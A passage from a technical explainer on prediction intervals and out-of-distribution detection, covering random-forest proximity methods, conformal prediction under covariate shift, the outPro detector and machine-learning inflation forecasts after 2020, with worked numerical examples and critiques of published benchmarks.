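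Both ends of the interval are training outcomes whatever the weights, so the interval, like the prediction, cannot go beyond the range of those outcomes. In the earlier forest with three splits, the queries at 5.2 and 500 both get a 90% interval from 3 to 5, which contains neither true outcome.

### Intervals from out-of-bag errors

Intervals built from errors can extend past the largest training outcome. The simplest method takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the out-of-bag errors from all training cases and adds each to every prediction. If the percentiles are −4 and +4, a prediction of 60 gets an interval from 56 to 64.

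The drawback is that every prediction gets the same width. Suppose half the days are mild, with errors spread evenly between −1 and +1, and half are hot, with errors spread evenly between −5 and +5. An interval of ±4 contains 100% of the errors on mild days but only 80% on hot days, or 90% overall. Separate intervals of ±0.9 for mild days and ±4.5 for hot days would give 90% coverage on both and reduce the mean width from 8 to 5.4.

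Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, use RF-GAP weights to get local intervals of this kind without having to define the groups. Their method, RF-FIRE, works as follows:

1. Find the k training cases with the highest weights for the new input.
2. Collect the out-of-bag errors of those cases, as true outcome minus prediction.
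3. Add the 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors to the forest's prediction.

By default, k is the number of training cases with any weight at all, so it varies from one input to the next. If k equals the size of the training set, the method turns back into the one with a constant width. (The paper's printed formula subtracts the lower percentile instead of adding it. That contradicts its own description, and would put the lower end above the prediction whenever the percentile is negative.)

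Rhodes and colleagues compared RF-FIRE with constant-width intervals and quantile regression forests on 35 standard regression datasets, at five target coverage levels from 70% to 99%. About 200 neighbours were generally enough to reach the target coverage. To combine width and coverage in one number, they defined a balanced interval score, where higher is better:

score = 1 / [width × (1 + |coverage − target|)].

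RF-FIRE averaged 1.971, compared with 1.847 for constant-width intervals and 1.759 for quantile regression forests. The standard errors were at most 0.026, so RF-FIRE's lead is unlikely to be noise.

However, the score penalizes missed coverage only lightly. A 90% interval with width 1 and correct coverage scores 1. An interval half as wide that covers only 70% of outcomes scores 1/(0.5 × 1.2), or 1.67. An interval of zero width has an infinite score even if it never contains the outcome. A higher average therefore shows that RF-FIRE balances width and coverage better by this formula, but someone who needs 90% coverage should check coverage separately.

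### Trust scores for classification

For classification, the same researchers propose two trust scores under the name RF-ICE. One is an expected classification rate, which is the total weight of the training cases that the forest classifies correctly out of bag:

trust(i) = Σⱼ w(i, j) 1{out-of-bag prediction for j is correct}.

If correctly classified cases have 80% of the weight, the trust score is 0.8. The other score, conformity, is the sum of the k highest proximities to cases of one class divided by the sum of the k highest proximities to cases of all other classes.

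They tested both on 72 datasets by measuring how accuracy changes as the forest rejects the least trusted cases. The average area under the curve was 0.965 for RF-ICE conformity and 0.964 for an earlier conformity score. This gap is too small to matter, given that each score's results had a standard deviation of about 0.07. The expected classification rate reached 0.932, hardly better than the 0.929 for a much simpler score, the difference between the forest's two highest class probabilities.

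The expected classification rate can be high even when the trees disagree, as the example of the two towns shows. Suppose the forest classifies demand as high or low and gets every training day right. On the strange day when the first town is cold and the second is hot, half the weight falls on cold days and half on hot days. The forest classified all of those days correctly, so the trust score is 1, the maximum, although the trees are evenly split. The conformity ratio for that day is about 1, which marks it as ambiguous.

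Neither the test on 35 datasets nor the one on 72 included shifted inputs. Rhodes and colleagues explicitly assume that training and test data come from the same process, and they describe no test in which that assumption fails. Their results are evidence that a model's errors on similar cases predict its error on a new case that resembles the training data.

### Errors borrowed from the edge of the data

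RF-FIRE doesn't limit how far away the k nearest cases can be, so it uses their errors even for a query far outside the data.

Suppose the hottest training days, at about 36 °C, have demand near 60 units and out-of-bag errors between −3 and +3. A query at 45 °C reaches the same leaves as those days, so its interval is roughly 57 to 63. If demand rises by 2 units per degree, the true value is 78. A query at 60 °C gets the same interval, but its true value is 108. Trust scores have the same problem. If the forest classifies the cases at the edge correctly, a query at any distance beyond them gets a score near 1.

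Intervals may widen a little at the edge of the training data. When the hottest day is out of bag, the tree has to predict it from cooler days, so the error tends to be larger and positive. But the extra width depends on the gap between the hottest day and the next few, not on the query's distance from the data.

### Making the width grow with distance

A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty depends directly on distance. It treats the outcomes at two inputs as correlated, and a formula chosen by the modeller says how fast the correlation falls as the inputs move apart. Before the model sees any data, it gives the outcome at every input the same variance, s², known as the prior variance. Each training case reduces the variance nearby. With one training case, measured without noise, the variance at distance d is

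variance(d) = s² (1 − ρ(d)²), where ρ(d) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²).

The length ℓ controls how far a training case's influence reaches. With s = 10 and ℓ = 1, the standard deviation is 2.0 at distance 0.2, 8.0 at distance 1, 9.9 at distance 2, and about 10 beyond that. As the distance grows, the prediction also returns to the prior mean, which is often the average outcome.

This model would distinguish 5.2 from 500, but not 10 from 500. Far from the data, the 90% interval stays at the prior mean ±16.4 regardless of distance. That is about the right width if outcomes there vary about as much as they do in the training data. If demand keeps rising with temperature, the true value eventually leaves the interval and stays outside it. A modeller can estimate s and ℓ from the training data, but cannot tell from those data whether the same values hold elsewhere.

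The forecaster can also scale the interval by an unfamiliarity score. Let u be the distance to the nearest training case, and let the half-width be q × (1 + u). To find q, the forecaster divides each absolute held-out error by that case's 1 + u and takes the 90th percentile of the results. If q is 2, an input with u = 0 gets ±2 and an input with u = 9 gets ±20. This works only if the score keeps growing with distance, which rules out a score computed from proximities.

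The formula for the growth is a guess, because held-out cases can show that errors grow with u among familiar inputs, but not which curve the errors follow beyond them. Suppose all held-out cases have u between 0 and 0.5. Over that range, 1 + u rises from 1 to 1.5, while 1 + u² rises from 1 to 1.25. The two formulas fit the held-out errors almost equally well, and q could be about 2 for both. At u = 9, the first gives a half-width of 20 and the second gives 164.

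The third option is to assume a limit on how fast the outcome can change. If it changes by at most 2 units per unit of distance, an input at distance 3 from a training case with outcome 60 must have an outcome between 54 and 66. Every training case gives a range like this, and the true outcome must lie where they all overlap. Noise in the outcomes widens the range further.

Unlike the Gaussian process's interval, this range keeps growing with distance from the training data. Its bounds are also absolute, with no probability attached, so it is often much wider than a 90% interval. If two training cases show a steeper change than the assumed limit allows, the limit is too low. But training data cannot prove that the limit is high enough, because the outcome may change faster where there are no data. If the true rate beyond the data is 5 per unit, the outcome at distance 3 can be 15 units away,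 far outside the ±6.

How noise enters the data also affects how much a model can learn about inputs outside the data's range. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, in connection with an earlier regression method called engression. Most regression models assume Y = f(X) + ε, where noise is added to the outcome. Engression assumes Y = f(X + η), where noise is added to the input before f is applied. On a day recorded as 36 °C, some households may have experienced 38 °C, so their demand carries information about f at 38 °C. Under that assumption, a model can extrapolate in certain conditions. If the noise was in the outcome instead, the same spread in demand carries no information about f at 38 °C.

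### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets intervals from errors on held-out cases and guarantees their coverage. It works with any model, and requires no assumption about the shape of the data. The common version, split conformal prediction, trains the model on one part of the data and sets aside the rest as calibration cases. With 99 calibration cases, a 90% interval takes three steps:

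1. Compute the absolute error of the model on each calibration case.
2. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, q.
3. Report the prediction plus or minus q for every new input.

The guarantee holds because the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, provided the case is drawn like the calibration cases. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, the method uses the calibration error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the allowed miss rate. With fewer than 9 calibration cases, the rank for a 90% interval is larger than n, so the interval has to be infinite.

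This formula doesn't depend on where the new input lies, so a query at 45 °C gets the same ±q as an ordinary day. The guarantee doesn't apply to the 45 °C day, because that day wasn't drawn from the same distribution as the others.

### Weighting the calibration cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends conformal prediction to covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Each input x gets a weight w(x), the density of new inputs at x divided by the density of training inputs there. If hot days are three times as common in the new data as in the training data, a hot day has a weight of 3. Calibration errors from hot days then count for more, so the weighted calibration set resembles the new data.

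The new input also has a weight, but its error is unknown. The method treats that error as infinite, which is the most cautious choice. It then sorts all the errors from smallest to largest and adds up their weights in that order until the sum reaches 90% of the total.

Suppose each of the 99 calibration cases has weight 1. The interval for a query then depends on the query's own weight:

| Weight of the query | Total weight | 90% of the total | Half-width of the interval |
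|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90th smallest error |
| 5 | 104 | 93.6 | 94th smallest error |
| 11 | 110 | 99 | largest error |
| 12 | 111 | 99.9 | infinite |

If the new input's weight is above 11, the calibration cases hold less than 90% of the total weight, so even counting every error up to the largest doesn't reach 90%. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that the interval is infinite if and only if the calibration cases' share of the weight is below 1 − α. An infinite interval contains every possible outcome, so it amounts to abstention.

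The width therefore grows with the query's weight up to the largest error in the calibration set, then jumps to infinity. This is a sensible limit on finite widths for a method that assumes nothing about what lies beyond the errors it has observed.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and resampled the rest to make some inputs more common. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes before resampling. After resampling, they covered 82.2%, while weighted intervals covered 90.8%. The researchers knew the exact weights in this comparison because they had chosen the resampling rule. The shifted inputs came from the original dataset, so the test shows how the intervals handle a change in the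 mix of familiar inputs, not extrapolation.

In practice, the weights can be estimated by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the training set has equal numbers of each, an input that the classifier gives a 75% probability of being new has a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3. This method needs a sizeable collection of new inputs, because a single unfamiliar query isn't enough to estimate the distribution it came from.

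Uneven weights also make the calibration set effectively smaller. A common formula for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size is 99 when 99 cases have equal weights, but about 4 when one case has weight 99 and the other 98 have weight 1. If one case has weight 2,000 and all others, including the query, have weight 1, the half-width is always that case's error, even if it is the smallest or largest. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes how an unusually small error on such a case narrows the interval and makes coverage too low, while a large error makes coverage too high.

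*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) shows how often weighted prediction intervals become infinite, which amounts to abstaining. Where the effective calibration sample was large, the method rarely abstained, and its intervals covered 94 to 97% of outcomes. Under hard shift, it abstained on every point of some datasets. The paper describes this as appropriate, because the calibration cases carry no information about the new region. But on a small yacht dataset, with an effective sample size of 19, the method abstained on 31% of points with no shift at all. Abstention under milder shift also occurred with exact weights, so it came from small effective samples. An infinite interval can therefore mean either that an input is unfamiliar or that the calibration set is too small.

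The guarantee holds under two conditions. First, new inputs must occur only where calibration inputs can occur, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally. If 45 °C was impossible in the calibration data, computing its weight requires dividing by zero. Second, the relation between input and outcome must not have changed. If households have since bought air conditioners, the same temperature may lead to a different outcome. The weights cannot correct for this, so the intervals will be wrong even though they are still finite.

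### An empty set for a new class

For classification, conformal methods return a set of labels instead of an interval. The set contains every label that looks plausible for the case, and an ambiguous case may get two or three. If the method tests each label separately, a case that fails every test gets an empty set. Medical researchers use a similar kind of rejection for patients who resemble no known group.

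Han, Xu and Guan (2024), in *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection*, use this in a method called CSForest. It needs a batch of unlabeled new cases, and it trains the forest to distinguish each known class from the others and from the new batch. The forest then scores how much each case looks like each class. When CSForest compares a new case with a training case, it uses only trees that were trained on neither, much as out-of-bag error does.

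A label k enters the set if

(1 + number of training cases in class k that score no higher than the new case) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ α,

where nₖ is the number of training cases in the class. With 199 training cases and α = 0.05, the new case has to score at least as high as 9 of them. In other words, it must not look less like the class than nearly all of its known members.

Suppose the forest trains on images of the digits 0 to 5 and the new batch also contains sevens. The region where the sevens lie has many new cases and almost no training cases, so the trees learn to separate it from every known class. A seven then gets a low score for each digit from 0 to 5 and fails every test, so its prediction set is empty. The new cases serve the same purpose as the synthetic cases in RFuni, but they lie where the unfamiliar inputs are, so the trees can place splits beyond the range of the training data.

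In that experiment, with the digits 6 to 9 as the new classes, CSForest returned an empty set for roughly 90% of the new digits. It left out the true label for 4.9% of the familiar digits, as intended with α = 0.05. Over all test images, 9.1% of its sets contained a wrong label, compared with 23.7% for BCOPS and 43.2% for a forest with weighted conformal prediction. BCOPS is an older method that also uses the unlabelled batch but has to set aside half the data for calibration. The batch mixed new and familiar digits, a case that TOOD's scoring rule handles badly.

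The weighted forest got worse at detecting new digits as the samples grew. One possible reason is that more calibration data make abstention rarer, even for equally unfamiliar inputs. With 99 calibration cases of weight 1, a query triggers abstention only if its weight is above 11, but with 999 cases its weight must be above 111.

CSForest guarantees that the set contains the true label of a familiar case with probability at least 1 − 2α, which is 90% here, although actual coverage was close to 95%. The guarantee holds even if the known classes become more or less common and new classes appear, but it assumes that members of each known class look the same as before. If a new scanner makes every three look different, CSForest may give them the empty set.

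The size of the batch also matters. With only five new images of each digit, Han and colleagues found that CSForest failed to return an empty set for about 60% of the new digits. A method based on class densities, which doesn't use the batch, failed for about 95%. CSForest has almost nothing to separate when an unfamiliar case arrives alone, and it must be retrained for each new batch.

### Calibrating inside the data and testing outside

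Tests of prediction intervals usually split a dataset at random, so most test cases lie among the training cases. In *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026) reduced the inputs of eight standard datasets to their main directions of variation. They found that 46% to 99.6% of test points, depending on the dataset, lay inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every training point.

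To force extrapolation, they took one feature at a time and held out the roughly 10% of cases with the highest values. They tested 61 features three times each, for a total of 183 conditions. For each condition, they retrained the networks and set the width of the intervals using only cases with lower values of that feature. They then measured how often nominal 90% intervals contained the outcomes of the held-out cases.

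The paper's method, Stochastic Attention, adds randomness inside a neural network and uses the spread of repeated runs as the interval. One number, fitted to errors on held-out interior cases, sets the amount of randomness. The paper first multiplies each spread by a constant that also came from interior cases, then compares the method with four other ways to get a spread from a single network.

| Dataset | Stochastic Attention, random split | Stochastic Attention, top of a feature held out | Four other methods, top of a feature held out |
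|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 89% | 66% | 68–71% |
| Energy | 88% | 12% | 12–62% |
| Naval | 87% | 27% | 29–69% |
| Power | 67% | 59% | 90–94% |
| Kin8nm | 76% | 72% | 87–90% |
| Concrete | 79% | 70% | 77–90% |
| Protein | 52% | 46% | 89–93% |
| Wine | 36% | 42% | 90–94% |

On the energy dataset, Stochastic Attention's coverage fell from 88% on random splits to 12% on held-out cases. The four other methods fell from close to 90% to between 12% and 62%. On five other datasets, those four methods kept average coverage between 77% and 94% on held-out cases, while Stochastic Attention's intervals were too narrow even without a shift.

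Coverage fell most on Yacht, Energy and Naval, the three datasets on which the network was most accurate in ordinary tests. This is probably because small errors inside the data lead to narrow intervals, which even a moderate extrapolation error exceeds. On Wine, ordinary errors were already about 80% as large as the spread of the outcomes, so the intervals were wide enough to cover the extra error too. Good coverage outside the data may therefore come from a model that is also imprecise inside it.

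Training several networks helped in one case, Naval. Prediction intervals from a method that combines ten separately trained networks contained 91% of held-out outcomes there, while no single-network method reached 70%. Because training takes so much computation, the researchers ran the method on only 24 of the 183 conditions.

Yadav and colleagues also left one season out of the calibration data for a weather model. The constants for the comparison methods changed by at most 1.4%, and their calibration on the missing season hardly changed. But the network had trained on decades of weather from every season. Intervals can carry over to cases absent from the calibration data if the model has learned from similar ones.

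Split conformal prediction was tested only on random splits, where its 90% intervals covered 88 to 91% of outcomes. On the held-out cases, the width of its intervals would again have come from errors on interior cases, so it has no evident protection against the same fall in coverage. Weighted conformal prediction with exact weights would have given infinite intervals for the held-out cases, because no calibration case lies in their region.

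## Measuring unfamiliarity only in the variables that matter

A distance can grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data, but ordinary distances count irrelevant variables as much as relevant ones. Suppose a model has 100 independent, standardised variables, and only temperature affects the outcome. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a case is then the sum of its 100 squared values. This sum averages 100 for familiar cases and exceeds 124 for 5% of them.

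On a day when the temperature is 4 standard deviations above its mean, the squared distance averages 99 + 16 = 115, so a threshold of 124 usually fails to flag the day. When the temperature is ordinary but one irrelevant variable is 6 standard deviations from its mean, the average is 99 + 36 = 135, so the day is usually flagged even though the prediction is fine. A score based on temperature alone would flag the first day and not the second.

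Lu and Ishwaran designed outPro to flag small shifts in important variables and ignore odd values in irrelevant ones. It uses a random forest to decide which variables matter, then measures distance only in those.

### Choosing variables and neighbours

outPro selects variables with VarPro, which the same researchers introduced in *Model-independent variable selection via the rule-based variable priority* (2024). Suppose a leaf holds the days with a temperature above 30 °C and a lottery number below 500, and their mean demand is 60 units. Removing the condition on the lottery number adds many days, but the mean stays near 60. Removing the condition on temperature adds cool days, and the mean drops to perhaps 45. VarPro makes this comparison for many leaves and selects the variables whose standardised importance exceeds a cutoff.

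outPro then scores a new input in five steps:

1. Send the input down every tree and record the leaf it reaches.
2. For each of these leaves and each selected variable s, remove the leaf's conditions on s and keep the others. The result is a larger box, open along s.
3. For each training case i, count how many of the boxes open along s contain it. Call this count nₛ(i), and the total over all selected variables n(i).
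4. Rank the training cases by W(i) = n(i) × Σₛ pₛ(i)(1 − pₛ(i)), where pₛ(i) = nₛ(i)/n(i).
5. Take the K cases with the highest W, where K is typically 50 or more, and average their weighted distances from the new input.

The sum in step 4 measures how evenly a case's counts are spread over the selected variables. A training case that meets every condition of a leaf is in all of that leaf's larger boxes. A case that fails only the condition on temperature is in just one of them, and a case that fails conditions on two variables is in none. With three selected variables, the ranking works like this:

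| Training case | Counts for the three variables | n | Evenness | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares a leaf with the input in 100 trees | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 2/3 | 200 |
| Fails only on temperature in 300 trees | 300, 0, 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails on one variable in 300 trees, 100 times on each | 100, 100, 100 | 300 | 2/3 | 200 |

So the ranking gives credit for near misses, which raw proximity ignores, but only if they involve different variables. (The paper illustrates the step with a training case that is in two of a single leaf's three larger boxes. Its own definition rules this out, because a case in any two of the boxes meets every condition and is therefore in the third as well.)

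If VarPro selects only one variable, the evenness is zero for every training case and the ranking no longer works. To avoid this, when fewer than two variables pass the cutoff, the software uses all the variables that VarPro ranked.

### Bringing back the size of the gap

The inputs 5.2 and 500 in the earlier forest with three splits reach the same leaves, so the first four steps cannot distinguish them. The last step can, because it uses the values themselves and not just their order. One of the distances that Lu and Ishwaran tested is the weighted Manhattan distance,

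D(x, x′) = Σₛ wₛ |xₛ − x′ₛ|,

where each variable is in units of its training standard deviation and the weights wₛ come from VarPro's importance scores. The forest in that example has only five training cases, so all five serve as neighbours. Before standardising, the average distance is 2.2 for the input at 5.2 and 497 for the input at 500. Training case 5 is on average 2.5 from the other four, so a threshold based on training scores would accept 5.2 and flag 500.

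Most of the weight goes to the strongest variables. According to the software manual, *Package {varPro}* (Lu, Shear and colleagues, 2026), the program squares the importance scores before scaling them to add up to 1. Two variables with scores of 2 and 1 therefore get weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

The paper's default is a product instead of a sum:

D(x, x′) = Πₛ (|xₛ − x′ₛ| + ε)^wₛ,

where ε is a tiny constant. Lu and Ishwaran write that this distance stays low only when two cases are close in all the relevant variables. In fact, one close match is enough to make it low. Take the strange day when one town is cold and its neighbour is hot, and compare it with a cold training day. If the temperatures differ by 0.01 standard deviations in the first town and by 4 in the second, and the weights are equal, the product distance is √(0.01 × 4) = 0.2. Two days that differ by 0.5 in both towns have a product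 distance of 0.5, so the strange day looks more familiar. The Manhattan distances, about 2 and 0.5, put the days in the right order. Averaging over 50 or more neighbours softens the problem, since few of them will match so closely.

The Mahalanobis version has a different problem. The paper's formula uses signed differences, but the code in *R/utilities_outpro.R* takes their absolute values first. For two towns whose temperatures have a correlation of 0.9, differences of (2, 2) and (2, −2) should give distances of 2.1 and 8.9. With absolute values, both give 2.1 (ignoring the importance weights), so the distance is no larger when one town is unusually warm and the other unusually cold than when both are unusually warm. If the published experiments ran this code, their results for outPro with Mahalanobis distance don't apply to the printed formula.

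In the February 2026 version of the help page *outpro*, the software's default was still the product distance, with neighbours chosen by the forest. The changelog *varPro 3.3.0* lists a new, faster option that skips the larger boxes and finds the nearest training cases in the selected variables. According to Lu and colleagues, this option is now the default, with weighted Manhattan distance. The paper's experiments don't include this simpler method, so they can't show how much steps 1 to 4 add once the variables have been chosen.

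### When a shifted case is an anomaly

The first test of outPro uses a well-known simulation by the statistician Jerome Friedman. It has ten variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, of which only five affect the outcome:

Y = 10 sin(πX₁X₂) + 20(X₃ − 0.5)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅ + noise.

Lu and Ishwaran generated 100 datasets of 2,000 cases and used 80% of each for training. They ranked the variables by importance with gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, then created anomalies by shifting the top 10% of variables in the test cases. With ten variables, this means shifting one. They tried five shift sizes, from 0.05 to 2 standard deviations, and chose the direction at random for each case.

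A shifted case isn't necessarily an anomaly. If a value moves from 0.40 to 0.41, the result is as ordinary as the original. Lu and Ishwaran point out that studies often overlook this and label every shifted case as OOD. They labelled a case as anomalous only if the shift pushed a value below 0 or above 1. For one variable, the probability of this equals the size of the shift on the scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of such a variable is 1/√12, or about 0.289, which gives the following shares:

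| Shift in standard deviations | Shift on the scale from 0 to 1 | Cases pushed outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.014 | 1.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.072 | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 14.4% |
| 1 | 0.289 | 28.9% |
| 2 | 0.577 | 57.7% |

Labelling every shifted case as an anomaly would be wrong for 98.6% of them at the smallest shift and 42% at the largest. If several independent variables shift by amounts δⱼ, each measured as a fraction of the width of that variable's range, the share of cases outside the range is 1 − Πⱼ(1 − |δⱼ|), as long as no |δⱼ| exceeds 1. Shifting all ten variables by 0.05 standard deviations would put 13.5% of cases outside the range.

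For shifts of up to half a standard deviation, almost all versions of outPro had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than every other method. The product distance did best, closely followed by Manhattan distance. For shifts of 1 and 2 standard deviations, Gaussian processes and methods based on distance or density inside a neural network nearly caught up. All methods scored higher on larger shifts, partly because the share of anomalies was higher. If every test case is shifted, random scores would get an area of about 0.014 at the smallest shift and 0.58 at the largest.

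The labelling rule is an improvement, but it also makes the task easy for a method the paper doesn't test, which is to score each input by how far any of its values lies outside the training range. This would rank most of the anomalies at the top. With 1,600 training cases, the largest training value of each variable is usually about 0.9994. A familiar test case will occasionally exceed it, typically by less than 0.001, while cases pushed out by the smallest shift exceed it by up to 0.015.

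The anomalies from the smallest shift are also nearly harmless. Shifting X₄ by this amount changes the outcome by at most 0.14, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A detector that finds these anomalies is sensitive, but its warning would be of almost no use to a forecaster.

Some of the competing methods are weak baselines. Lu and Ishwaran had to adapt several of them from classification, and their version of conformal prediction flags an input if its prediction is far from the median prediction. It would flag a hot day with a correct forecast of high demand, and miss an absurd input whose prediction is near the median. Its low scores are therefore little evidence of how well conformal prediction works as people normally use it.

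### Artificial anomalies in real data

Real variables don't have a known range, and they depend on one another. For their tests on real datasets, Lu and Ishwaran therefore built anomalies with a Gaussian copula, a model that separates the distribution of each variable from the dependence between variables. It replaces each value with its percentile, and each percentile with the matching value of a standard normal distribution. A correlation matrix for these normal scores then describes the dependence. The researchers generated anomalies in three ways:

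- "Warp" moves percentiles towards 0 or 100, which makes extreme values more common but keeps them within the observed range.
- "Joint" takes a training case and moves its normal scores a long way in a random direction, which creates unusual combinations.
- "Support" moves a case outward from the centre and extends each variable beyond its observed range.

They applied these to 61 regression datasets with 10 to 124 variables and 47 to 1,066 cases, again changing only the 10% of variables that gradient boosting ranked highest. They repeated each test 100 times. The outPro versions were the leading group for joint and support anomalies, and the version using Manhattan distance had the best average rank for both.

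For warped cases, plain Mahalanobis distance in all the variables ranked first, ahead of a nearest-neighbour distance computed inside a neural network and of outPro with Mahalanobis distance. This result follows from the labels. Many warped cases are still ordinary, so the researchers labelled a case as anomalous only if the Mahalanobis distance of its normal scores exceeded the 95th percentile for the training data. Plain Mahalanobis distance computes almost the same quantity from the original values, so its first place is weak evidence that it would do well elsewhere. For the joint and support anomalies, the researchers counted every generated case as anomalous without checking where it lay relative to the training data.

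The next test used gene-expression data from five cancer studies, with 78 to 240 patients and 475 to 881 genes each after filtering. All versions of outPro ranked ahead of the other methods. The product distance was no longer the best version, and Lu and Ishwaran suggest that multiplying differences over many informative genes amplifies noise. The test excluded plain Mahalanobis distance, which had done best on warped cases in the 61 datasets, because a covariance matrix has no inverse when there are more genes than patients. To compare methods designed for regression, the researchers replaced patients' survival with the risk predicted by a random survival forest. OutPro then trained another forest on those predictions, which may also have helped it.

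### Unfamiliar patients and surgical advice

Lu and Ishwaran also used outPro to study how many lymph nodes surgeons should remove when operating on adenocarcinoma of the oesophagus. Their data covered 6,142 surgical patients, with 35 variables per patient. They focused on patients with deeply invasive tumours and cancer in at least one lymph node. For each cutoff from 0 to 30, they held out the patients in this group who had at least that many nodes removed, trained on everyone else, and computed the average unfamiliarity percentile of the held-out patients.

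The percentile fell as the cutoff rose. It dropped below 95 at about 3 removed nodes for patients with 1 to 6 cancerous nodes, and at about 30 for patients with 7 or more. Since a surgeon doesn't know during the operation how many nodes are cancerous, Lu and Ishwaran advise removing about 30 for suspected deeply invasive tumours. An earlier survival analysis of the same registry put the best number between 29 and 50.

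The unfamiliarity scores add little support for this advice. At a cutoff of 0, the training data contain no patients with both a deeply invasive tumour and a cancerous node, so the held-out patients score as unfamiliar. At a cutoff of 30, the training data include all such patients who had up to 29 nodes removed, so the held-out patients have close counterparts and the score falls. It would fall even if removing more nodes had no effect on survival, because it measures whether the model has trained on similar patients, not whether those patients did well. The case for removing 30 nodes therefore depends on the earlier survival analysis.

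### Testing the premise

outPro's benchmarks test only half of its premise. The researchers placed every anomaly in variables that predict the outcome, which favours a detector that looks only there. Gradient boosting and random forests also build their rankings from similar trees, so outPro was likely to select the variables that the researchers had altered. No test changes an irrelevant variable alone and counts the false alarms, although avoiding those alarms is a main reason to use the method.

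The benchmarks also don't measure the danger Lu and Ishwaran describe, which is that the relation between input and outcome may have changed for some inputs. Their artificial cases have altered inputs but no outcomes, so the tests cannot show whether the model's predictions were worse for flagged cases. Like any score computed from inputs alone, outPro cannot detect a change in that relation if the inputs stay the same.

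Friedman's formula shows that a variable's importance within the training data can be a poor guide to the error it causes outside the training range. Between 0 and 1, X₃ and X₅ contribute almost equally to the variation in the outcome, with standard deviations of 1.49 and 1.44. If the formula still holds beyond that range and one of these variables takes the value 1.5, a forest predicts roughly as if the value were 1. The resulting error is about 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 for X₅, but about 20 × (1² − 0.5²) = 15 for X₃. Weights based on importance inside the range would treat the two inputs as about equally unfamiliar, although the error for X₃ is six times as large.

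Research on neural networks gives mixed support for measuring unfamiliarity only in what matters to the prediction. Ghosal, Sun and Li train a network to rely on its most relevant dimensions, and report that distances then separate familiar inputs from OOD ones better. Zongur (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divides a network's internal values into a part that strongly affects the classifier's output and a part that barely does. For large shifts, however, the part that barely affects the output separated familiar inputs from OOD ones better than the undivided values did. Similarly, *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) reports that restoring sensitivity to weak signals outside the main directions raised AUROC from 0.797 to 0.949 for sensor failures such as random noise.

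A variable that has no effect on the outcome can still be worth monitoring because it may reveal a sensor failure. For example, a weather station's battery voltage does not affect electricity demand, so VarPro would discard it. But a voltage far below any in the training data may mean that the thermometer, which the model depends on, is failing. An unusual value in such a variable is a reason to check the data before using the prediction.

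A variable can also count as irrelevant only because it hardly varied during training, like the number of air conditioners when no household in the training data owned one. Lu and colleagues state that outPro omits variables with zero standard deviation in the training data, so it misses a change in such a variable, just as raw proximity does. Setting the software to use all variables doesn't help, because it still omits the constant ones. The program returns a list of the constant variables it dropped during scoring, so a user can check each one separately and flag any new input whose value differs from the training constant. A variable that varied slightly in training is harder to catch, because it can fall below the importance cutoff without appearing on that list. Checking every recorded variable against its training range, including those VarPro discarded, covers both cases.

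## Inflation forecasts after the collapse of spring 2020

The shutdown of the US economy in the second quarter of 2020 gave forecasting models inputs unlike anything in their training data. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2025) compares seven models and traces their forecasts back to the past quarters that produced them. Consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 4.5% in the third quarter of 2020, but every model's forecast was lower, and some were as low as −5%.

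The models' training data covered only 1961 to 2019, so even a forecast for 2022 combined current inputs with outcomes from before the pandemic. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026), in slides also titled *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, count 1,732 inputs, including lags and moving averages. Nobody can interpret that many coefficients, but the training data contain only 235 quarters, and economists know the history of many of them. This makes it practical to explain a forecast by its weights on past quarters.

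### Rewriting a forecast as weighted history

Suppose a model predicts inflation from one input, the change in oil prices, scaled so that its average is 0. It has three past quarters to learn from:

| Quarter | Input | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1% |
| B | 0 | 2% |
| C | +1 | 6% |

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty, λ, that shrinks the slope towards zero. With λ = 2, the slope is (−1 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 6) / (1 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 1.25. Average inflation is 3%, so if the input falls to −4, four times the drop in quarter A, the forecast is 3 − 4 × 1.25 = −2%.

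Each past outcome enters this calculation twice, once through the average and once through the slope. Collecting everything that multiplies the outcome of quarter i gives its weight for a new input x:

wᵢ = 1/3 + x xᵢ / 4.

For x = −4, the weights are 1.33 for A, 0.33 for B and −0.67 for C. The weighted sum is 1.33 × 1 + 0.33 × 2 − 0.67 × 6 = −2%, the same forecast as before.

The forecast is negative even though prices rose in all three past quarters. Most of the predicted drop comes from quarter C. Oil prices rose in C but fell in the new quarter, so the regression treats C's high inflation as evidence of low inflation now.

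With many inputs, centred on their averages, the weights are

w = x Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where x holds the new inputs and each row of X holds the inputs of one past quarter. The first part, x Xᵀ, measures how similar the new quarter is to each past one. The second part adjusts for past quarters that resemble one another.

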